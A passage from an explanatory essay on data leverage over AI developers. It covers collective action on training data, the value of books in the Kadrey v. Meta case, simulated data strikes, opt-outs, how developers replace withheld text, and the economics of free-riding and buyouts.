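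The guarantee is much weaker for groups, because it allows k people together to change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one person and about 22,000 for ten. A firm can therefore guarantee that no individual has much influence and still be open to influence from a well-organised group.

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) tested this on CVs, two sets of images and bank marketing records. In all four, a collective needed more members to succeed when privacy was stronger. The paper's bound on success rises with the collective's size and falls as the noise increases. The noise also made the firm's model less accurate, so a firm could not rule out collective influence this way without making its model uncompetitive.

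Several collectives can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to groups that act at the same time. The extended formula has a second penalty, which is large when other groups use similar signals for different labels and zero when all the groups want the same label.

Mistakes within a single collective can do similar damage. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In some cases, these errors reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% of the data and a 40% error rate. The larger collective still had more members following the instructions (0.3% of the data, compared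 with 0.225%), so it seems it would have done better without the members who made mistakes.

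## What groups are worth, and simulated data strikes

A few hundred people can change what a model does by altering their data in the same way, but usually not by withholding it. The effect of withholding depends on how much the whole group's data is worth. Developers rarely publish such figures, but a copyright case against Meta has revealed some, for single books and for large collections of them.

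### One book and a library of books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's lawyers argued in their *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". An expert witness for Meta said that one book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, and that this was no different from noise. Nick Vincent, the computer scientist who led the work on data leverage, quotes the figure from a Vanity Fair article in an April 2025 post, *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI*.

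Meta's own researchers had meanwhile tested books in bulk. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider report by Barr and Dixit, describes the tests based on an internal document that the lawsuit made public. The researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, a large pirate library, then retrained the model. In this kind of experiment, called an ablation, a developer changes one component to see what it contributes. Using fiction, science and technology books raised the score on a test called BoolQ by 4.5%, and using fiction alone raised it by 6%. On another test, SIQA, the gains were as high as 5.5%.

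The two sets of figures are compatible because 0.06% is only an upper limit. The experiment could not detect a smaller effect, so the true effect of one book could be far smaller. If each of two million books in a training set raised a score by 0.06 percentage points, together they would raise it by 120,000 points, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100.

With diminishing returns, the leave-one-out values of the books can't add up to more than the gain from all of them together. Even if the two million books raised a model's score from 0 to 100, the average leave-one-out value would be at most 0.00005 points. If they raised the score by 6 points, it would be at most 0.000003 points, which is 20,000 times smaller than the witness's limit. A single book could still have a larger effect on a test with questions about it.

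Chance alone can produce much larger changes than 0.06 points. BoolQ has 15,942 yes/no questions, so 0.06% is fewer than ten answers. In the experiment described earlier, the scores of three versions of one model differed by up to 1.7 points on a single test. Vincent endorses AI researcher Lucas Beyer's warning that a figure like 0.06 points means little unless you know the model's size, the length of training, the details of the benchmark and the variation between runs.

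The same warning applies to the figures for whole collections. The gap between 4.5% and 6% is small enough that it could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that science books are harmful. The gains also depend on what the books replaced. If Meta removed poor web pages to make room for them, part of the gain came from losing those pages. A scaling law that treats all tokens alike would predict no gain from such an exchange, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

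It is also unclear what the model learned from the books. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* gives the example of a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*. Vincent said a model could answer it with certainty only if Tolkien's books were in its training data. But BoolQ normally supplies a short passage containing the answer, so the model may have improved because it read better, not because it knew Tolkien. Either would be valuable to Meta, but many other well-written books could teach a model to read.

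There are reasons to expect books to help in this more general way. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that books are long, consistent and generally well written, which helps a model handle large amounts of text at once. About two thirds of the data for the first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, where writing quality varies widely.

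Both sides had legal reasons for what they said about the books' value. Meta was defending the copying of millions of books, so it needed to argue that they were indispensable in bulk. It was also denying that anyone could have sold a licence for a single book, so it needed to argue that each was worthless on its own. The authors had to show that their books were valuable but not necessary. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), their lawyers pointed out that Meta had developed versions of its models without LibGen, and argued that the pirated books only made the models marginally better relative to some competitors'.

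In June 2025 the court ruled for Meta on the training claim without needing to choose between these accounts. It held that losing licence fees for this kind of use does not count as harm under copyright law, whether or not a market for such licences exists. The ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and the judge thought that a better-supported argument about AI-written books competing with human ones might often succeed.

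### Which group to value

Vincent argues that the 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author acts alone. At the other extreme, if everyone who had ever produced data acted together, they could claim credit for all of a model's performance. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but no technical fact determines which group in between is right. He argues that the appropriate size for a market or a lawsuit depends on how well the people who create the data can coordinate and bargain. He recommends publishing values for economic sectors, firms, groups of firms and perhaps particular interest groups, but probably not for individual people or books.

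In the running example, an analyst using the same model and data could report anything from less than a billionth of a nat for one contributor to 9.9 nats for everybody, depending on the group chosen.

One objection is that a group that cannot organise has no bargaining value. If novelists cannot refuse together, a developer will deal with them one at a time and can ignore the damage a joint refusal would do. Meta made a version of this argument in court. Authors usually keep the right to license their books for AI training, so a developer that wanted permission would need hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of separate negotiations. By contrast, a large newspaper owns decades of its own articles, and a platform such as Reddit can supply a great deal of conversation in one deal. On this view, such organisations have bargaining value that novelists as a group lack.

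The authors' lawyers replied that publishers can get their authors' consent and negotiate for all of them, so the low marginal value of a single book does not prevent a market from forming. That is plausible, but someone would have to assemble the group.

The objection is correct about what a group can demand today, but it is a poor reason to measure only existing groups, because people need to know what a group is worth before deciding whether to organise it. Suppose it would cost $2 million to bring 50,000 translators into an association. The effort may be worthwhile if losing their work would cost a developer $20 million, but not if it would cost $500,000.

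An organised group must also be able to keep its data from the developer. Meta had already downloaded the books in *Kadrey* from pirate libraries, so even a united association of novelists could not have removed those copies by declining to sell a licence, unless a court or a new law supported the refusal.

### Simulated strikes on film recommendations

The first simulations of data strikes tested recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or videos. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used ratings from MovieLens, a research website where people rate films and receive suggestions. They removed some users' ratings, trained the system on the rest and measured how much worse its recommendations became. They also varied who took part and compared data strikes with boycotts.

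In a boycott, people stop using the service, so the company loses both their business and their data, whereas people in a data strike may keep using it but withhold their data. A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and recommends ten films to each. A user who gets personal recommendations enjoys six of the ten, while a user with no ratings on file gets a standard list of popular films and enjoys four.

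If 300 people strike, their own successful recommendations fall from six to four each. The other 700 also do slightly worse, because the system has fewer people to learn from. If their average falls to 5.9, total successful recommendations drop 11%, from 6,000 to 5,330. The strikers account for 600 of the 670 lost recommendations. If the same 300 people boycott the service, the total falls 31%, to 4,130, but nearly all of that drop comes from losing them as customers.

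Vincent, Hecht and Sen concluded that data strikes can be effective, and that users have more power over technology companies than customers have over other kinds of business. A shop that loses customers can serve the rest as well as before, but a recommender system that loses users' data gets worse for the remaining users. They also warned that organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

Organizers can call a general strike, which anyone may join, or a targeted one. Vincent and colleagues explain that a targeted strike asks people to withhold particular data or recruits particularly valuable participants. Citing the 2019 simulations, they give the example of strikers who make recommendations worse for one genre of film but not others. Heavy users are also good recruits because they have disproportionate influence on these systems.

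Suppose 5% of users supply 60% of all ratings of horror films. In a general strike by a random 5% of users, the system would lose about 5% of its horror ratings and would probably still recommend horror films well. If the horror enthusiasts struck instead, it would lose 60% of those ratings, and horror fans would notice the damage. A company that tracked only the average quality of recommendations across all genres could miss it, because that average might barely change in either case.

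A general strike is easier to start, because an organiser can ask everyone to delete whatever they are willing to delete. There is some evidence that many people would be interested. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of technology to protest against a company, and 30% said they were already doing so. However, people who stop using a service may not delete their data. In a study of people who had left the dating app Grindr, only a minority of those who deleted the app also tried to close their accounts or remove their personal data.

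### Giving the same data to a rival

Because data has diminishing returns, giving it to a small competitor that has little affects performance more than withholding it from a large company that would still have plenty. Vincent and Hecht (2021) called this kind of giving "conscious data contribution" and simulated it in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* In some of their simulations, a small competitor got 80% of the way to the large company's best possible performance when 20% of users gave it their data.

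The running example shows the same asymmetry. If 20% of the contributors withdrew their text, the developer's loss would rise by about 0.005 nats under the 2022 constants. If they gave that text to a new company with no other data, it could train a model of the same size on 3 trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.91, which is 0.05 nats above the original developer's 1.86. A group whose withdrawal would do the developer little damage could therefore supply enough text for a competitor to nearly match it on average loss.

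A company building a competing language model, though, can often get enough text without contributors' help. Anyone can download Common Crawl, so giving a new company a public blog adds little to what it could already collect. The company would also need the computing power to train on 3 trillion tokens, which contributors can't provide by sharing their writing. Giving data to a competitor is more promising when the data is hard to get elsewhere, such as people's conversations with a chatbot, private archives or experts' judgements of a model's answers.

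### What carries over to language models

Diminishing returns apply to both kinds of system, so a small random strike does little to either. A targeted strike is more effective against both. A strike by horror fans is like the village historian withdrawing the only web pages about a village, except that the fans have to coordinate.

A recommender system, however, needs a person's own ratings to predict that person's tastes, and other people's ratings cannot fully replace them. A chatbot can answer a novelist's questions without the novelist's books. The strikers in the film example caused most of the damage by making the service worse for themselves, and that damage would largely disappear with a language model. Writers who withheld their work would lose less as users, but they would also put less pressure on the developer.

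Film ratings and public text also differ in how widely they are copied. A company usually has the only full record of how its users rated films, so deletion can remove the data completely. Public text exists in many places, and developers keep the collections they downloaded years ago. A blogger who blocks a crawler today stops the developer from collecting future posts, but not from training on old ones.

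The simulations also involved far fewer contributors than a large language model has. Even their percentages are hard to apply to such a model, because the loss from a 20% strike depends on both the share of data that leaves and the amount that remains. A film service with 10,000 users would probably notice losing 2,000 of them more than a language-model developer would notice losing 20 million contributors out of 100 million.

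### Models trained without restricted text

Website owners have been carrying out an uncoordinated data strike since about 2023 by telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. *Consent in Crisis* found that in a single year, such restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the tokens in the C4 web corpus and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources.

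Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what developers lose by respecting opt-out requests. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, and called the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". For general knowledge, the gap was close to zero. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, models did worse when the training data excluded major publishers.

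We would expect this from the earlier arguments. Under the 2022 constants, removing a random 5% of the 15 trillion tokens in the running example would raise the loss by about 0.001 nats, less than changing the random seed did in the 50-million-parameter model. General knowledge appears on so many websites that the remaining ones can supply it. Medical publishers hold much of the detailed writing in their field, so their absence is easier to notice.

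The experiment probably understates what a determined strike could do, because copies and quotations remained on other sites and the owners had not chosen their targets together. The models were also small. Larger models retain more rare knowledge, so they could lose more from the missing sites.

Respecting opt-outs has since proved practical for a much larger model. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models from a Swiss public research project, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, the same as in the running example, and applied websites' current opt-outs even to pages that crawlers had collected earlier. The models performed about as well as other leading models with fully public training data, but nobody trained an identical 70-billion-parameter model without the exclusions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exclusions.

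A stricter test is to train only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have given everyone permission to use, which amounts to a strike by almost everybody else. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, including scientific papers, computer code, old books and government documents. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one for 1 trillion tokens and the other for 2 trillion. The models were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar computing power but without this restriction.

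That is strong evidence that a useful model doesn't require unlicensed text. But Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and developers now train on far more data. Eight terabytes is very roughly 2 trillion tokens, about a seventh as many as in the running example. The open collection will also always be short of some kinds of writing, since few novelists, journalists or ordinary bloggers publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work.

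### How developers replace missing text

All these estimates of damage assume that the developer does not replace the withheld data. In practice, it can repeat the text it still has, or generate or buy more.

**Repeating text.** Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, some of them repeated. Going through the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text. After that, each repetition helped less, and eventually further repetition was worthless. They summarised this in a formula:

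D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. D′ is the amount of entirely new text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, estimated at about 15.4, determines how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. D′ never exceeds about 16.4 times U, however often the developer repeats the text.

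The table applies this to the running example, using the 2022 constants. In each row, the developer repeats the remaining text until it has trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Text withheld | Passes over the remaining text | Equivalent amount of new text | Increase in loss without repetition | Increase in loss with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 14.8 trillion tokens | 0.018 nats | 0.0004 nats |
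| 90% | 10 | 11.7 trillion tokens | 0.076 nats | 0.006 nats |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 trillion tokens | 0.22 nats | 0.055 nats |

If half of all contributors left, repeating the other half's text once would undo about 98% of the damage. A 90% strike would do less harm to a developer that repeats the remaining text than a 50% strike would do to one that doesn't. The last row is probably too optimistic, because a model with 70 billion parameters could start to memorise such a small set instead of learning general patterns. The formula also comes from much smaller experiments, so the other rows are only rough estimates.

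Developers may be able to get still more from limited text by using more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined repeated training on the same text with stronger safeguards against memorisation, larger models and averaging the outputs of several models. The team estimated that this combination could match its standard method with about a fifth of the data, although the experiments used only 200 million tokens.

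None of this replaces information that appears only in the missing text. If the only website that names the founder of a village brass band is missing, training on other websites ten times will not supply the name.

Developers can also train on synthetic text, which a model produces by rewriting existing documents or composing new ones. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models to find out how much this helps. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text, and synthetic textbooks alone gave a noticeably higher loss on many kinds of writing.

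Synthetic text can therefore greatly extend a supply of human writing, but in these experiments it worked best alongside a large amount of the original. Training only on synthetic text can degrade a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each of a series of models on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models' output became increasingly poor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid this by keeping the original human text and adding synthetic text to it. A developer facing a data strike would normally still have its old collections, so the risk of collapse gives strikers little leverage.

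Synthetic text may restore some of what strikers withdraw. A model trained before the strike has already learned from their writing, and a developer can use it to generate training text for a new model. Common knowledge would easily survive this process, but rare facts would be less likely to, because the older model may never have learned them. The new model would also lack anything the strikers wrote later.

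Licensing archives gives a developer human writing it would otherwise lack, but large quantities are hard to obtain. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* quotes an internal Meta document from June 2024 that set a goal of getting about 10% to 20% of Llama 4's text from licences. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 1.5 to 3 trillion, or as much text as 10 to 20 million long novels. Meta quotes the same document's conclusion that no reasonable licensing budget could supply the tens of trillions of high-quality tokens an advanced model needs. Meta had a legal interest in stressing this difficulty, but the document predates its brief by ten months.

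Licences are more useful for filling particular gaps. The June 2024 document describes a "gap approach", in which Meta would pay only for books missing from the pirate collection it had downloaded, and would contact the publishers with the most missing titles. A publisher's bargaining position therefore depended on how many of its books Meta lacked. A publisher with a large and famous catalogue might be offered nothing if pirates had copied all of it, while a smaller one whose books they had not copied could expect Meta to contact it.

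## Why contributors free-ride or sell

Even when a group's data is worth a lot to a developer, each member decides separately whether to withhold their own. Suppose a contributor who withholds data loses something worth c, such as readers, and a concession from the developer is worth b to every contributor, including those who did nothing to win it. Economists call a benefit like this a public good. Free-riding is enjoying it without giving up anything to win it.

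In the simplest version, the concession grows in proportion to the number of strikers. For example, a royalty for all writers might rise with the amount of text withheld. Suppose the benefit to each contributor, b, is $1,000 if all 100 million contributors in the running example join, and the cost of joining, c, is $1. Each additional striker then raises everybody's benefit by b/n, or a thousandth of a cent. Someone who joins pays a dollar to get that back, however many others have joined, so staying out is the dominant choice. If everyone reasons this way, they all get nothing, although each would have been $999 better off if everyone had joined.

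Huberman and Glance, in *Diversity and Collective Action*, give the general condition for this trap:

b > c > b/n

The first inequality means everyone gains if all take part, and the second means nobody gains from their own participation. As n grows, b/n shrinks, so almost any cost satisfies the second inequality.

### Olson's argument about group size

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest, even when all the members agree on what it is. As a group grows, each member receives a smaller share of the total benefit, and it becomes less likely that one member or a few would gain enough to bear the whole cost themselves. Larger groups are also more expensive to organise.

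Olson explained the existence of large trade unions and professional associations mainly by compulsion and "selective incentives". Compulsion includes rules that make union membership a condition of employment, and selective incentives are benefits that only members receive. A doctor might join a medical association for its insurance and its journal, and the association could then spend the doctor's fees on lobbying. A data strike as described so far has neither compulsion nor selective incentives.

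One reply is that larger groups can find it easier to act. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that this depends on whether a good takes more resources to provide when more people enjoy it. A compensation fund of $10 billion would give 100 million writers $100 each, but 200 million writers only $50 each. But a change in how a chatbot treats writers' work may take the strikers no more effort to win for 200 million people than for 100 million. Larger groups are also more likely to include some people with unusually large resources or a strong interest in the result. These people can form a critical mass that wins the benefit while everyone else free-rides.

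This reply is somewhat persuasive for training data because contributors supply such unequal amounts of text. In the German academic collection described earlier, 37 websites supplied half the tokens, so only those 37 would need to join a strike to withhold half the text. Suppose a concession is worth $50 million to a large publisher, withholding costs it $5 million, and its participation raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Joining is worthwhile because the expected gain of $10 million exceeds the cost. A blogger could still face the original problem, but the strike might not need bloggers.

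The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with evidence from communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described a Swiss village where nobody was allowed to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The successful communities tended to have clear membership, rules that members had helped to make, monitoring, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom also drew on laboratory experiments in which people typically contributed about half their money to a common pot in the first round, then less as they saw others holding back. Many people seem willing to cooperate as long as enough others do.

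These communities had far fewer members than a language model has contributors, and their members could see who was cheating. Some withholding is also visible, since anyone can check a website's robots.txt file to see whether its owner has asked AI crawlers to stay away. But outsiders can't easily check whether a user has switched off training on their chatbot conversations.

Huberman and Glance put a number on how far this kind of conditional cooperation can stretch. In their model, people reconsider their choice repeatedly and believe that cooperating will encourage others to do the same, although less so in a larger group. The largest group that can keep cooperating indefinitely is:

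n* = R × (b/c − 1) + b/c

Here R is the number of times a person expects to reconsider before the interaction ends. With b/c at 1,000 and R at 50, the limit is about 51,000 people. A strike of 100 million would require an R of about 100,000. Someone who reconsidered every day would have to expect the interaction to last more than 270 years.

The exact limit is only an illustration, because it depends on an assumption about how much people think one person influences others. A more robust result is that cooperation in a group above the limit can last a long time and then collapse suddenly. In the model, chance errors make cooperation look lower than it is. If it seems to fall below a critical level, people start to defect, which gives others a reason to follow. An organiser who sees steady participation for months therefore can't conclude that the strike is stable.

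### The chance of being pivotal

A developer might ignore a strike until it reaches a certain size, then concede all at once. If it concedes only when at least T people withhold, a contributor is pivotal when exactly T − 1 others join. Let p be the probability of this. Joining is worth b × p on average and costs c, so for someone who counts only their own benefit, it pays when:

p × b > c

Suppose each of the other 99,999,999 contributors independently joins with a probability of 10%. Turnout then averages 10 million, with a standard deviation of √(100,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3,000. If the threshold is exactly 10 million, the binomial formula gives:

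p ≈ 1/(3,000 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.00013

The table shows what happens with b at $1,000 and c at $1.

| Threshold | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain from joining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (10%) | 1.3 in 10,000 | 13 cents | $1 |
| 10,010,000 (10.01%) | 1 in 2 million | 0.05 cents | $1 |
| 11,000,000 (11%) | effectively zero | effectively zero | $1 |

Joining isn't worthwhile in any of these cases. Even in the first, the best possible for the organiser, it would be worthwhile only if each person valued the concession at more than about $7,500. At 11%, the threshold is 333 standard deviations above the average, and p has more than 23,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

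That last figure is unrealistically small because it depends on everyone knowing the 10% probability exactly, and a real contributor would be much less sure. If someone thinks turnout is equally likely to be any number from 5 million to 15 million, the chance of any particular number is one in 10 million, whether the threshold is 10% or 11%. The expected gain is then a hundredth of a cent. Uncertainty therefore rules out both the absurdly small probabilities and the relatively favourable 1.3 in 10,000.

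Joining is worth more in smaller groups. With 100 contributors, a 10% chance that each joins and a threshold of ten, the probability p that one contributor's decision determines whether the group reaches the threshold is about 13%, and joining has an expected value of about $130. Under the same favourable assumptions, joining would still be worthwhile in groups of up to about 1.8 million contributors.

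News that others are joining can help or hurt recruitment. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) gives the example of two colleagues with a joint project. They are certain to finish it if both work, and finish it with probability q if only one does. When q is 90%, a colleague who expects the other to work adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success by working too. When q is 10%, working adds 90 points. Confidence that others will take part therefore encourages people when the goal is hard to reach, but tempts them to free-ride when it is easy.

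Studies of protests cited by Basak and colleagues show both effects. Russian cities where people got their news from the same platform had more protests, but in an experiment in Hong Kong, potential protesters were more inclined to stay at home after learning that others would take part. An organiser who needs 10 million strikers might gain support by announcing that 9 million have signed up, but lose it by announcing 12 million.

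### Which outcomes are stable

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. When the threshold is at least two, the threshold game has an equilibrium in which nobody joins, because a single striker would pay $1 and achieve nothing.

There are also many equilibria in which exactly the required number join. If the threshold is 10 million and exactly 10 million people withhold, each striker is certain to be pivotal. A striker who left would save $1 but lose a concession worth $1,000. Everyone else gets the concession without joining, so they have no reason to join. But if 10,000,001 people withhold, any one of them could leave and still get the concession.

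The 10% turnout in the table is not an equilibrium. The expected gain from joining is at most 13 cents, so people who care only about their own benefit would not keep joining at that rate. With the same threshold, costs and benefits, the only equilibrium in which everyone has the same probability of joining is one where that probability is zero.

The equilibria with exactly 10 million strikers require implausible precision. Suppose each striker has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to act, perhaps because of a mistake in a website's settings. On average, ten strikers will then fail. The chance that all the others succeed is about 1 in 22,000, so taking part is worth less than 5 cents. Recruiting a few spare strikers would help only if the organiser could closely predict the number of failures.

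*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) proves a general version of this result for one party making offers to many others. Each small participant's chance of being pivotal tends to zero as the group grows, if the expected number of failures grows without limit. This holds even if each person is very unlikely to fail and the outcome changes sharply at a threshold.

Unequal contributors create a further difficulty. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) models participants who give up everything they have or nothing, with everyone's reward growing with the total given. In one example, ten people have 2 units each and five people have 5 units each. The project needs 12 units, and if it succeeds, each person receives 35% of the total. Six small participants can form an equilibrium, because each gives up 2 and receives 4.2. Three large ones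 can too, because each gives up 5 and receives 5.25. But no mixed group is stable. A large participant will join only if the total is at least 14.3, and at that level, a small participant can leave without making the project fail.

A strike that combines a few newspapers with many bloggers could have a similar problem. The newspapers might join only if the strike is big enough to win a large concession, and in a strike that big, no single blogger's absence would matter.

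### The rising price of a defector

A developer can also pay people to leave a strike. Under the scaling law, one contributor's marginal value grows as others withdraw. The table gives this value in dollars, using the 2022 constants and the earlier assumption that each nat of reduction in loss is worth about $1 billion to the developer.

| Share withholding | Marginal value compared with no strike | Most the developer would pay one defector |
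|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24 cents |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 27 cents |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 58 cents |
| 90% | 19 times | $4.50 |
| 99% | 363 times | $86 |

A striker who sells gets the payment and no longer bears the $1 cost of striking. The striker gives up b × p, the value of the concession times the chance that this one defection prevents it. That was at most 13 cents in the threshold example, so many strikers would do better by defecting even without payment. A successful strike also lets the developer offer them more.

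Text from early defectors is also worth more than text from later ones. If 90 million people are on strike, text from the first million to return is worth about $4.25 per person to the developer, while text from the last person to return is worth only 24 cents. Anyone who expects the strike to collapse therefore has a reason to sell before the others do.

These prices are upper limits on what the developer would pay. It might need to offer only slightly more than nothing, because 90 million people with interchangeable text would be competing to sell it. The developer could also train repeatedly on the text it still has, as described earlier. By the repetition formula, a defector's data would then be worth about 73 cents after a 90% strike instead of $4.50. Contributors with unusual data could expect larger offers, because repeating other people's text doesn't replace theirs.

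### What other people's data already reveals

The price a contributor will accept also depends on how much others have disclosed. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect, called a data externality, for platforms that buy personal data to predict people's tastes or behaviour. Suppose two people have almost identical tastes. If one sells her data, the platform can predict the other's tastes too, so the second person has little privacy left to protect and will accept a low price. Once the second person is selling, the first will accept a low price for the same reason. The platform can therefore buy both people's data for almost nothing, however much they value their privacy.

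In the model, the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each person just enough to make up for the extra privacy they lose by selling. If L is the share of the uncertainty about someone that other people's data has already removed, the price in a simple case is:

price = v × (1 − L)² / (2 − L)

Here v is what a complete loss of privacy would cost the person. If v is $100 and the data is a noisy measure of the person's taste in music, selling it when nobody else has sold removes half the uncertainty about that taste, so the price is $50. If one other person with identical taste has already sold, L is 1/2 and the price falls to about $17. After nine such sales, it is 91 cents, and after 99, it is one cent.

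The platform may even pay less in total for more data. Suppose two people each value their privacy at $100, and their tastes have a correlation of 0.9. Buying data from only one costs $50, but buying from both costs about $22 each, or $44 in total. If the platform offers both people any price between $22 and $50, there are two equilibria, one in which both sell and one in which neither does. As in a data strike, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

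Low prices are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about their data. When the correlation between two people's data is 0.9, the platform would buy from both even if each valued their privacy at 2.8 times what the information was worth to the platform. The sale would then leave the platform and the two people worse off in total. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

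In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) consider a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that uses it to set prices. The company pays each consumer in proportion to how much their data improves the firm's predictions when added to everybody else's. If the data is anonymous, the firm learns only about overall demand, and each extra person adds very little. As the number of people grows, the payment to each falls toward zero, and the total stays below a fixed limit. If that limit were $1,000, then 1,000 people could get at most $1 each, while 100 million could get at most a thousandth of a cent each. But the company's profit grows in proportion to the number of people.

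Payments do not fall to zero when the data identifies individuals whose tastes can't be fully predicted from other people's data. A developer teaching a model English is more like a buyer of anonymous data, because many people's writing can teach the model the same patterns. But a developer building an assistant around one person's habits needs that person's own records and may have to pay more for them.

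The models of privacy apply only partly to writers. Someone who withholds essays to stop a chatbot from learning a regional dialect has less reason to continue once a thousand neighbours have contributed theirs. But someone who objects to unpaid use of their work has the same objection however many neighbours take part. Other people's data reduces what the developer will offer them without necessarily reducing what they would accept.

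Requiring consent does not remove the externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that inferences from data one person validly agreed to share can harm someone else. Rules about collecting data therefore don't prevent this harm, but limits on what a company may infer might.

### Divide-and-conquer offers

A developer can break a strike more cheaply by offering different people different terms. Suppose two photographers' agencies, Alder and Birch, refuse to license their archives. The developer will grant each agency a concession worth $100 if both hold out, but no concession if either signs.

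If the developer offers each agency $1 to sign, there are two equilibria, one where both refuse and one where both sign. If Alder expects Birch to refuse, it should refuse too, because $100 is more than $1. If it expects Birch to sign, it should sign, because $1 is more than nothing. The developer can't be sure which equilibrium will happen.

It can remove the doubt by offering Alder $101 and Birch $1. In the table, each cell gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second.

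| | Birch refuses | Birch signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder refuses** | $100, $100 | $0, $1 |
| **Alder signs** | $101, $0 | $101, $1 |

Alder now does better by signing, no matter what Birch does. Birch can work this out, and since the concession is lost once Alder signs, Birch takes the $1. The developer has paid $102 in total to avoid a concession worth $200 to the agencies. If the concession would have cost the developer $150, the developer has saved $48.

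Segal's 1999 model covers many situations in which one agent's deal affects others, including a divide-and-conquer scheme in which a monopolist pays customers not to buy from a rival. The rival will enter the market only if enough customers are free to buy from it, so each customer who accepts the payment makes competition less likely for the others.

*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) extends the offers to any number of people. The first person accepts no matter what the others do, the second accepts given that the first has, and so on. Chan shows that such offers remain best for the buyer under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium people will reach. When the people share a public good, the buyer should begin with those who value it least, however important their contributions are. If the concession were worth only $40 to Alder, the developer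 could offer it $41 and break the strike for $42 in total.

Having more strikers than necessary makes it more expensive for the developer to buy them out. Suppose six agencies must refuse for the strike to succeed, and exactly six have joined. The developer can pay one of them $101 and the other five $1 each, for a total of $106. If ten have joined, the strike can still succeed until only five are left, so the developer must pay $101 to each of the first five and $1 to each of the rest, for a total of $510. But with spare members, each agency also has less reason to take part, since the strike could succeed without it, so an organiser has to choose between protection from buyouts and protection from free-riding.

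Even a divide-and-conquer scheme can be cheap when there are many small sellers. Bergemann and colleagues show that in their model with anonymous data, total payments under the scheme grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of people, while the value of the data grows in proportion to that number. For 100 million people, the upper limit on payments is only about 13 times the limit without the scheme.

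Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that the strategy can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an unexpected offer doesn't change what agents believe about the others' offers. In the example, Birch accepts $1 only because it knows Alder has a reason to sign. A developer using this strategy would therefore want other contributors to know about its first deals.

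The strategy also depends on offering the agencies different terms. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when a buyer must offer everyone the same contracts. If the developer had to offer both agencies the same terms, guaranteeing Alder's signature would cost $202, which is more than the concession. The developer could still offer each agency $1 and hope that each expects the other to sign.

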